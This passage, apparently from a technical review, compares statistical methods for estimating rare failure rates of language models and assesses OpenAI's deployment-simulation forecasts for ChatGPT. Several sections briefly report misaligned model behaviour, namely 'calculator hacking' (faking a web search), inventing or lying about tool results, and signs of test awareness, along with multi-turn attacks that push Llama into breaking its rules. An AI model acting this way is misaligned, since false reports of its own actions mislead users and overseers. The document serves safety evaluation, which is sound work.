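4. Use this one batch to estimate the failure rates of the original versions.

The last step allows two estimates. One is the usual importance-sampling estimate. The other, *score extrapolation*, calculates how fast the probability of each sampled failure changes with α. The average over the failures gives s, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate P at the anchor α*. The rate at any other point β is then approximately

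P(β) ≈ P(α*) · exp[(β − α*)s].

In the example with secret tokens, the anchor was at α = 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 replies (12%) failed. If the slope were 2, the estimated rate at α = 0 would be 0.12 × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000.

The team compared these extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 *targets*, each one version of the model with one prompt. For 37 of them, the estimate fell within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, and each direct count included at least five failures.

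Reweighting worked well for the 29 targets where the reply was a single expression that usually fails in only one way. Its median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation from the same batch. When the cross-entropy method chose the proposal from a labelled pilot run, reweighting's median error fell to a factor of 1.19, but this took about four times as many labels.

The other 12 targets were complete functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows seven of these functions. *Coverage* is the share of the reference failures whose code also appeared among the failures sampled from the proposals. The last three columns give each estimate divided by the reference rate, so a perfect estimate would score 1.

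| Task and version | Reference rate (failures) | Coverage | Extrapolated | Reweighted, same batch | Reweighted, proposal from pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 12 in 100,000 (21) | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 10 in 100,000 (5) | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 in 100,000 (8) | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Login tokens, later | 110 in 100,000 (23) | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
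| Encryption, earlier | 390 in 100,000 (20) | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key generation, later | 9 in 100,000 (18) | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Text patterns, later | 19 in 100,000 (29) | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the proposal failed in 309 of its 1,024 replies. But none of the code behind the 21 reference failures had appeared under the proposals, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the reference rate. The 95% interval for that ratio, 0.8% to 2.0%, was narrow and wrong because it reflected only the failures in the batch.

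The second row shows the opposite error, an estimate 11 times too high. The proposal had raised the overall failure rate from about 1 in 10,000 to 9%, so the average weight of a failure should have been about 0.001. The estimate came mainly from a single failure, and the size of the error implies that this failure had a weight of about 1.1, meaning the proposal had hardly changed the probability of that reply. The size of the error is very uncertain, because the reference contains only five failures and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.19 to 52.

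Both errors have the same cause as the problem with ordinary histories in the two-group example. Most batches contain none of the neglected failures, and the few that contain one produce an estimate that is far too high.

Reweighting worked better than extrapolation when coverage was at least 90%. For all seven functions with that coverage, both reweighted estimates were within a factor of 1.6 of the reference, while one extrapolated estimate was five times too high.

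Counting successes doesn't reveal this pattern, because extrapolation and reweighting with the pilot-chosen proposal each came within a factor of three of the known rate on ten of the 12 functions. Extrapolation's two misses were off by factors of eight and five, one too low and one too high. Reweighting's two misses were both too low, by factors of about 60 and 18.

The file-conversion task suggests how coverage can fail. Training taught the model to load a file with a safe function instead of an unsafe one. In every failure in the reference samples from the later versions, the code used the safe function but didn't handle an error that the function can raise. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the missing error handling doesn't demonstrate the original security hole. Training had made the old failure so rare that one it hadn't targeted dominated the count. A proposal that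 reverses the training mostly brings back the old failure.

Tilting harder can also remove a kind of failure from the sample. In a separate experiment with 35 targets, the team moved the proposal beyond the anchor. At two units past the anchor, all 35 reweighted estimates were within a factor of three. At three units, the median error was still only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single piece of code had supplied 99.1% of that target's estimate at two units, and it was missing from the batch at three.

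Small pilot runs have the same weakness. With 32 labelled replies at each candidate setting, 95% of the errors were below a factor of 1.84. With 16, two pilots missed an important kind of failure, and the 95th percentile of the errors rose to a factor of 4.52.

### Extrapolation as a rival

Score extrapolation requires the logarithm of the failure rate to follow a straight line from the anchor to the target. No theorem guarantees this, and the labelled batch gives the slope only at the anchor. The method doesn't require the proposal to produce each kind of failure in the right proportion.

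The assumption failed badly on one task because the anchor was too far along the scale, where 698 of 1,024 replies failed and the failure rate was levelling off. Extrapolation would have given rates 10.8 and 71 times too high for the two versions, while the reweighted estimates were within 6% of the references. ALE now gives no extrapolated estimate when more than half of the batch fails, so these two targets aren't among the 41. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after drawing the reference samples for the task. Counting both targets as misses would make the result 37 out of 43.

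An earlier method, *logit-path extrapolation*, measures the slope without importance weights. It labels batches at several points between a model and a less safe version of it, then fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates. With the same number of labels, Reichherzer and colleagues found a median error of 2.11 for a line through four points and 1.35 for the slope from one batch. Both methods need far fewer labels than direct counting. When the team took 1,024 direct draws for each of 49 targets, 30 targets produced no failures.

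ALE reports the reweighted estimate as a cross-check on the extrapolated one. A large gap between the two is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure. Kind A happens once in a million replies, and each of five steps toward the proposal makes it ten times as common. Kind B happens once in 100,000 replies at every step. The true failure rate for both kinds combined is 1.1 in 100,000.

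After five steps, kind A appears in 10% of replies. A batch of 1,000 replies contains about 100 of these failures, and 99% of batches contain no kind B failures. Extrapolation and reweighting then both give a rate of 0.1 in 100,000, which is 11 times too low. With several hundred thousand draws or more, reweighting would start to include kind B in about the right proportion. Extrapolation from the same anchor would still be wrong, because kind B is too small a share of the failures there to affect the slope.

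The file-conversion results are similar. Between steps 8 and 9 of training, the reference rate fell only slightly, from 10 to 8 in 100,000. The extrapolated estimate fell from 8.6 to 1.0 in 100,000, probably because it followed the old failure, which further training kept reducing. The reweighted estimates at step 9 were also too low. The close agreement between the extrapolated estimate and the reference rate at step 8 may therefore have been luck.

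The evidence for ALE comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The team chose the function tasks by hand, favouring those with several kinds of failure, so the share of large errors in the table doesn't show how common such errors would be elsewhere.

Another kind of extrapolation concerns the number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how the highest risk among a set of queries grows as a model receives more of them. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

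1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one query in 10,000 has a failure probability above 10%. A set of 10,000 incoming queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query, but a test set of 2,000 has only an 18% chance. A forecast therefore often has to extend the observed distribution into a range where it has no data. Jones's team does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. According to Angell and colleagues, the team found that estimating each query's probability of a harmful reply by repeated sampling took too much computation, so it used the probability of one hand-written answer instead.

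Angell and colleagues replaced that stand-in with their weighted estimates. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test therefore doesn't show how well the forecast works for new kinds of request. The forecast also predicts only the highest risks, whereas the failure rate μ is an average over all queries.

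### From replies to histories

Tilting the replies to a fixed prompt estimates r(h), the probability of failure after one history h. This helps when a model fails once in 100,000 replies whatever the history, since tilting the histories can't help there. A tester could combine the two methods by using risk scores to draw histories from a log and then drawing tilted replies to each one. The full weight would be the history's weight times the reply's weight, and the estimate would still be unbiased. None of these studies tested this combination against a reference rate.

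The choice of histories would probably limit its accuracy. In the rewriting experiment by Angell and colleagues, the estimated risk differed about 200,000-fold between two wordings of the same request. If r(h) varies that much, even sampling a thousand replies to each of a hundred histories would reveal little about a dangerous history not among them.

Wu and Hilton averaged over inputs, but only strings of independent tokens. All four studies that used importance weights also knew the target distribution p exactly. A test on conversation histories would add errors from an incomplete log or an unrealistic user simulator, and drawing more samples wouldn't reduce those errors.

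The coverage problem carries over more directly. Suppose a developer trains a risk classifier on conversations in which the old model failed, then uses it to choose histories for testing the new one. Safety training may have fixed most of those failures and left others, such as bad advice that depends on a stored memory. The test would then rarely draw the histories that still cause failures, and most runs would produce an estimate that is far too low, with a narrow error interval. To measure coverage, the developer would need a sample of the new model's failures in real use. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting 100 failures would take about 10 million direct draws.

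## Experiments that split partial conversations

A trained proposal can miss a kind of failure because it changes how likely each reply or history is. *Splitting* keeps those probabilities at their real-use values. The tester runs a set of conversations from p, pauses them at set points, copies those that look closer to failure and drops some of the others. Each copied conversation's probability is divided among its copies. Since every message comes from p, the weights contain no p/q ratios through which small differences in wording could build up over a long conversation.

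*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) lists several versions of splitting that engineers use. Fixed-level splitting sets the thresholds for copying in advance, while adaptive multilevel splitting sets them during the run, usually by keeping a fixed fraction of the most advanced samples. Subset simulation explores each level with a random walk. The version closest to a conversation test is the *weighted ensemble*, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. Liu, Didier and colleagues applied it to chatbots' replies in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

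### Ten conversations and two pauses

Suppose a user simulator defines p, and the tester wants the probability that the model's tenth reply is a failure. Ten conversations start with a weight of 0.1 each. The tester pauses them after turns 3 and 6 and groups them by whether the user is calm or tense. The tester then randomly draws five conversations from each group, with replacement, where conversations with more weight are more likely to be drawn, and divides the group's total weight equally among the five.

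| Stage | Calm | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at turn 3 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.80 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Leaving turn 3 | 5 × 0.16 = 0.80 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 |
| Arriving at turn 6 | 5 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.92 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Leaving turn 6 | 5 × 0.184 = 0.92 | 5 × 0.016 = 0.08 |
| Failures at turn 10 | none | 1 × 0.016 |

Between the pauses, three of the tense conversations calm down and move to the other group, where they keep their small weights. One conversation ends in a failure, so the estimate is 1.6%. Ten direct draws could only have given a multiple of 10%.

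To estimate the failure rate per turn, the tester has the judge label every reply and gives each reply the weight its conversation has at that turn. The tester divides the total weight of the failed replies by the total weight of all replies.

### Why any grouping rule works on average

Each partial conversation has a probability ψ of ending in failure if it simply continues. This probability is unknown, but the sum of each conversation's weight times its ψ has the same expected value from start to finish.

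The estimate is correct on average because the expected sum of each conversation's weight times ψ, its probability of ending in failure, stays the same throughout the experiment. Continuing a conversation can raise or lower its ψ, but the average change is zero. Resampling at a pause also preserves the expected sum. Suppose a group has total weight W and n places. A conversation of weight w fills each place with probability w/W, so it gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is w, regardless of n or how the conversations are grouped. At the start, the sum equals the true probability of failure. At the end, ψ is 1 for failures and 0 for all other conversations, so the sum is the estimate.

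The estimate is thus unbiased for any grouping rule that uses only what has happened so far and leaves every occupied group at least one place. A bad rule costs precision instead. Liu and colleagues show that each group adds

W²V/n

to the variance at a pause, where V is the variance of ψ within the group. If all members are equally likely to fail, V is zero and it doesn't matter which ones survive. If the group mixes dangerous conversations with harmless ones, chance decides how many of the dangerous ones remain.

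Suppose that 20% of the example's conversations are tense at turn 3, 40% of those are still tense at turn 6, and 20% of those fail at turn 10, while calm conversations never fail. The true failure probability is then 1.6%. With many conversations, grouping them by tone gives about a quarter of the variance of direct sampling, while splitting them into two random halves gives 25% more variance than direct sampling.

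### What the tester needs

Splitting needs no message probabilities, so the user simulator can be a closed model that returns only text. However, the tester must be able to resume a paused conversation several times. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* recommends saving everything the simulator needs to restart. For a chatbot, that means the transcript, the stored memory and any hidden goal or mood of the simulated user.

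Logs of real use can't supply the copies that splitting requires, because each user continued the conversation only once. A developer could start from logged histories and let a simulator write the continuations, but the estimate then depends on how realistic those continuations are.

A tester can also combine splitting with oversampling risky user profiles at the start. Each conversation then begins with a weight proportional to p(z)/q(z) instead of an equal weight, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

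### Weighted ensembles on single replies

Liu and colleagues split partial replies to fixed prompts rather than partial conversations. In their main experiment, TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, continued a story opening. A classifier marked about 13 of 1,048,576 directly drawn continuations as toxic, or 1.24 in 100,000.

Early in each story, the method grouped partial texts by similarity in the model's internal activations. Later, when the text was more informative, it grouped them by toxicity score. The comparison included two methods that learn a proposal. One is by Angell and colleagues, and the other is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a function to guide generation toward failures. Each run used 14,336 samples. The direct sampling figures in the table and the efficiency of the learned proposals were calculated from the reported reference rate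 and standard deviations.

| Method | Runs that estimated zero | Standard deviation, as a multiple of the reference rate | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 84% | 2.4 | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 3% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 6% | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 91% | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
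| Angell and colleagues' method | 11% | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The best grouping roughly halved the variance, a modest gain. Although nearly every run found toxic stories, the standard deviation of a single run was still larger than the rate being estimated. Grouping by score alone did worse than direct sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from a few opening words whether a story will turn toxic.

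Averaged over all runs, the estimates from the better groupings were within 1–4% of the reference rate. But the reference rate is based on 13 stories and has a relative error of about 28%, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to within 4%.

The second experiment used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,024 replies per run and 10,000 direct draws as the reference. These failures weren't very rare. For a disinformation request to Llama, the reference rate was 2.59%. The weighted ensemble gave 2.23% on average, compared with 1.79% for Angell and colleagues' method and 1.18% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. For a request about illegal goods, the reference was 0.25%, and the three methods gave 0.31%, 0.57% and zero, respectively.

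The weighted ensemble was closest to the reference in both cases, but it was no more precise than direct sampling would be, which is the harder test. On the disinformation request, 1,024 direct draws would have a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the weighted ensemble. On a hate-speech request, the figures were 0.60 and 0.76. Splitting had hardly made failures more common in the sample, so it could do little to reduce the variance.

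### When the definition of failure changes

A developer may tighten its safety rules after a test has finished. Liu and colleagues simulated this by lowering the toxicity threshold for another story prompt, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. They then relabelled the old samples without generating new ones.

Estimates from the two learned proposals were about 60% too low. Those proposals had concentrated on the original failures and seldom produced the newly included ones. The three weighted ensembles that used activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference, and the one that used only the score was 14% too high.

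The weighted ensemble remains unbiased after such a change because its samples represent everything the model does, including replies not previously counted as failures. Importance sampling is also unbiased in principle if its proposal covers all replies. In practice, a test built with either method to target the old failures may contain very few of the new ones.

### Multiplying moderate probabilities

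Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly narrow sets of outcomes that end with failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · P(F₃ given F₂) · …

The tester usually sets each threshold so that about a tenth of the samples pass. Five steps are then enough to reach failures with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100,000 samples, a hundredth of the number direct sampling requires.

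In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used the method to estimate how often models write excessively long answers. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens.

1. They drew 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution. A tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. A tenth of these reached 1,719 tokens.
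3. Repeating the process raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens.
4. In the final set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000.

The estimate from 3,700 answers was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. Sampling 3,700 answers directly would produce about one such answer. In the four cases where the team also ran direct sampling, the average estimates from subset simulation agreed with the direct estimates.

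The prompts were 40-token strings that a formula generated from random numbers and a small model's vocabulary, so they hardly resemble real messages. Changing the small model moved one estimate for a Nemotron model from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as rates in real use. The method also used answer length as a score, which rises gradually toward the failure, and most safety rules have no comparable scale.

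### A population with some hostile users

*SCARCE*, by Wang and colleagues, tries to learn that scale from examples. It represents each reply as a list of numbers taken from inside the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and scores the reply by how far it lies along the direction that separates failures from acceptable replies. Subset simulation then raises the threshold on this score.

In the test, a share η of a hypothetical population of users is hostile. An attacking model rewrote its requests over up to 20 turns to get Llama-3.1-8B to break its rules, and the team measured how often the attacks succeeded at five of those turns. The population's failure rate is η times the attacks' success rate. With success rates of 5–25% and one hostile user in 1,000, the failure rate is 5 to 25 per 100,000 turns.

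For hostile shares between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates had an average margin of error of about 28%, so the result shows only that the two agree within that margin. With a different score, which had been among the best in an earlier test on handwritten digits, the average error on the same attacks was 56.6%.

The population model is also very simple. It assumes that ordinary users cause practically no failures and that changing η changes nothing else. It therefore can't estimate failures such as excessive agreement with a well-meaning user, which may be the more common kind in real traffic.

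A high score isn't the same as a failure, so SCARCE corrects its estimate with labelled data:

failure rate = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. If 2 in 10,000 replies score highly, precision is 60%, and recall is 75%, the estimated failure rate is 1.6 in 10,000.

This correction is the weakest part of the method for a new model. When the team switched to another style of attack but kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42%. New labels reduced it to 2.9%. Measuring recall requires a representative sample of failures, including kinds that score low, and the difficulty of collecting one also made coverage hard to measure. Precision also depends on η, because harmless replies make up a larger share of high-scoring replies when hostile users are rarer.

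Wang and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about each level's estimate, the result is at most 20 times the true value with 95% confidence, even if the tester stops early. This limit doesn't account for errors introduced by this correction, and there is no matching limit on underestimates.

### Splitting activations instead of text

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the small models and rare tokens that Wu and Hilton had studied. Its method, GA-AMLS, samples the numbers in the model's last layer, just before they become token scores, and never searches for an input text. For each sample, it measures how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It discards the samples in which the token is furthest from first choice, copies the rest, and moves the copies slightly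 while keeping them typical of a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs.

Parulekar and Liu left out Wu and Hilton's correction, which is based on known rates, and importance sampling on the input text then often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The best method that extrapolates from activations tended to overestimate. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which of the two ranked higher depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates.

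The method's weak point is the fitted distribution. The copies are lists of numbers that may not correspond to any possible input, so their estimated probability is only as accurate as the fit. The paper attributes some severe underestimates to a poor fit. For conversation histories, the tester would need to fit the distribution to activations from real use, and the fit would matter most in the rare region, where data are scarcest. The method also covers only a single next token, not a full reply that a judge has to read.

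### Rewriting endings with a Markov chain

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs by editing completed ones. Their program cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. This produces a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before it. The team ran chains with ten strengths of the preference for extreme scores and reweighted all the samples to recover the original distribution. The model's own probabilities cancel in those weights, so the method needs only the texts. A tester could apply the method to conversations by cutting one at a random turn and having the user simulator and the chatbot write a new ending.

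The experiment measured how often TinyStories-8M writes stories that are very hard to read. Each approach generated about 400 million tokens. The chains reached scores that direct sampling never produced, and they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some of those estimates changed by almost their full size when the chains ran for twice as long. Dorman and colleagues judge them to be of the right order of magnitude.

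*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the same approach on five rare tokens with known probabilities, generating 128,000 texts for each. The score was the model's probability for the token.

| True probability | Estimate from Markov chains | Estimate from a trained proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 |
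| 1.8 in a million | 0 | 2.4 in a million |
| 1.2 in 10 million | 0 | 0.9 in 10 million |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 0 | 1.3 in 100 million |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens. The usual convergence check compares chains with one another, so it can't detect the problem when all of them have missed the event. The test used the same ten strengths for every token, and stronger or better-tuned ones might have worked better. But Dorman and colleagues themselves warn that all-or-nothing failures need a substitute score that changes smoothly, and a tester has to build that score before seeing many failures.

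### Gradual and sudden failures

The end of a turn is a practical place to split a conversation, because the next message depends on a transcript that is easy to save. However, none of these experiments paused and copied complete multi-turn conversations, so the evidence for doing so is indirect.

The gain from splitting depends mainly on how failures develop. Suppose a failure requires five stages of escalation, each with a 10% chance of following the last, and the tester can recognise every stage. Running 1,000 partial conversations per stage would ideally estimate the resulting rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 21%. If each stage takes a fifth of a conversation, this takes as much sampling as 1,000 full conversations. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million conversations for the same relative error. Suppose instead that the failure comes without warning in the last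 reply, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 whatever happened before. Then 1,000 conversations have a 1% chance of containing a failure, and copying them at earlier turns doesn't improve the estimate.

Among real failures, the slow erosion that Salmani and Lewis saw is a good candidate for splitting, but the raw chicken failure in *DailySafe* is a poor one because it gives no early sign of trouble.

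If the score misses one route to failure, the coverage problem returns in a milder form. Conversations that take that route stay in the large ordinary groups, where they get few copies and keep large weights. In the ten-conversation example, a failure in a calm conversation would have counted for 0.184, more than eleven times as much as the one that occurred. The developer can group conversations by the model's activations, which worked best for Liu and colleagues. Outsiders would have to rely on the text. Liu and colleagues suggest text-similarity models for this but have not tested them.

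Copies also make a test look more informative than it is. In the toxic-story experiment, about 77% of the final texts in the best configuration were toxic, or roughly 11,000 per run. If these texts had been independent and equally weighted, the relative error would have been about 1%. The actual standard deviation was 1.6 times the rate, because the weights were unequal and many of the texts shared their opening words. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also tested a method that repeatedly copied promising partial texts. Most of the resulting texts descended from a few openings, and the method was on average only 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling.

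A hundred failed conversations that all began with the same three turns are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. The tester can count how many separate starting conversations produced the failures, and repeat the whole procedure with new conversations. The spread between those independent runs gives a more reliable margin of error than the number of failures in any one run.

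## What real chatbot traffic shows

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published test that replays histories from real users. They sampled the histories directly from a log, uniformly and without weights. The test is still relevant to importance sampling, because sampling logs by risk score would reuse old histories in the same way. OpenAI could also measure each model's real failure rates after release, which gives outside readers reference rates they rarely get.

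### Simulating a release

In what the team calls *deployment simulation*, a new model continues old conversations. A fixed judge marks which replies are failures, and the team uses their share to forecast the real failure rate. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After release, the team applies the same judging to the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

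The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking judged the replies in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, and signs that the model thinks it is being tested.

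The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and Challenging Prompts 16.

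The gap of 12 to 7 overstates the simulation's advantage. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change in that category for each of the three releases, which accounts for three of its six misses. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 changes right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 changes concern GPT-5.4, the model with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

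Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs. Much of this correlation comes from stable differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than help with self-harm. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both forecasts have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

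The registered tests compared the simulation with these two rivals. For a forecast p and K failures among N turns, the score was the negative log-likelihood,

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

which is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation scored better, with the p-value for the average difference.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
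|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before anyone saw outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation failed its main test. Repeating the old rates did about as well, partly because many rates hardly changed. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. It also beat Challenging Prompts, but the final figure doesn't fully confirm this because the team found and fixed errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

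Another problem with the score is that common failures dominate it, so a method could pass this test while forecasting every rare category badly. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts but better by almost the same amount on lying about tools. The difference on self-harm was about 1/700 of the difference on fabricated facts.

A third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above 2.86 per 100,000 turns. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The audit found no new kind, but this rules one out at that rate only if the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times, as the team assumed. This assumption has some support, because the same audit, run retrospectively, would have caught the one new misalignment the team knows of in these releases.

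### Where the errors came from

*Calculator hacking* is a misalignment in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three.

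To find the cause of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to histories from its own deployment. This splits the total error into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on own histories) × (rate on own histories / rate on GPT-5.2's histories).

The first ratio measures the effect of the simulated environment. The histories and the model are the same as in real use, so any difference comes from how the replies were produced. The second ratio measures the effect of the shift in histories, since only their source changes. The two effects can partly cancel.

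The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that the software generating replies differed from the production version, and they have since changed it.

Tool use is harder to simulate, because a model that searches the web or edits files depends on things outside the conversation. The team used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones in pairs, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The judge was wrong 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original conversation,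 the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the environment check with a newer version of the pipeline. On GPT-5.5's own histories, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Most of the disallowed-content differences could be sampling noise, and the larger ones were mainly in rare categories. Several of the misalignment differences were too large to be sampling noise. Sampling more risky histories would therefore help with disallowed content, but importance weights cannot correct a faulty environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the pipeline.

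### Reusing an older model's histories

In the earlier example of nine old replies, correcting for them with weights would take about 500 billion draws. Williams and colleagues left such weights out, and their breakdown of the errors shows a resulting bias of at most about 2.5 times in 20 categories. That bias is much better than needing so many draws.

Importance sampling would not change this bias, because a correctly weighted sample from a log converges to the same number as a uniform one, and both contain the old model's replies. The figure of 2.5 comes from failures common enough to count, and from two successive models of one family. A rare failure that arises only after thirty turns depends on many more of the old model's replies, and nobody has measured the bias for such a case. The team warns against assuming that the result would hold after a large change in what a model can do.

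Failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions during a deployment may explain some of this. The team had sampled from long periods and later concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks would probably have been better.

Simulating a single reply can't show how a new model would change the course of a conversation. Suppose 1% of conversations with distressed users reach a crisis with the old model and 3% do with the new one. If both models fail equally often in a crisis, the simulation shows no difference, because all its crises come from the old model's log. In real use, the number of failures triples. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring for average rates over ordinary traffic,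 but it is weak evidence about failures that build up slowly, because they contribute little to those averages.

### A tilted test without known probabilities

Challenging Prompts resembles the proposals in earlier sections in that it is a tilted sample of real use. But OpenAI did not give each logged history a known probability of selection, so there is no q(h) from which to calculate importance weights.

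Williams and colleagues had to convert the results in another way. For each category, they took the failure rate x on the hard prompts and the production rate y for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and fitted the line

log y = α log x + β.

They then put GPT-5.4's hard-prompt result into the formula. The table gives the outcome in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Fitted line |
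|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The line was closer in three categories and badly wrong in two. On non-violent wrongdoing, the three earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the hard prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on none. The line therefore had to be extended far beyond its data, and its estimate was about 16 times too low. For violent wrongdoing, the line fitted to the earlier models slopes downward, so it predicts fewer failures in production for a model that fails on more of the hard prompts. Chance can easily produce such a slope, because each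 category's line has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three points.

These results are evidence against fitting a line to a hard test set, but not against importance sampling, which doesn't need such a line. Nobody can add the missing selection probabilities to Challenging Prompts afterwards, because histories on which earlier models behaved well had no chance of being selected. The comparison also doesn't show that proper reweighting would work on chatbot logs, since the team didn't try it.

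OpenAI could still use the hard prompts to train a risk score for sampling from its logs, but this could miss new kinds of failure, as described earlier.

### Public conversations as a substitute

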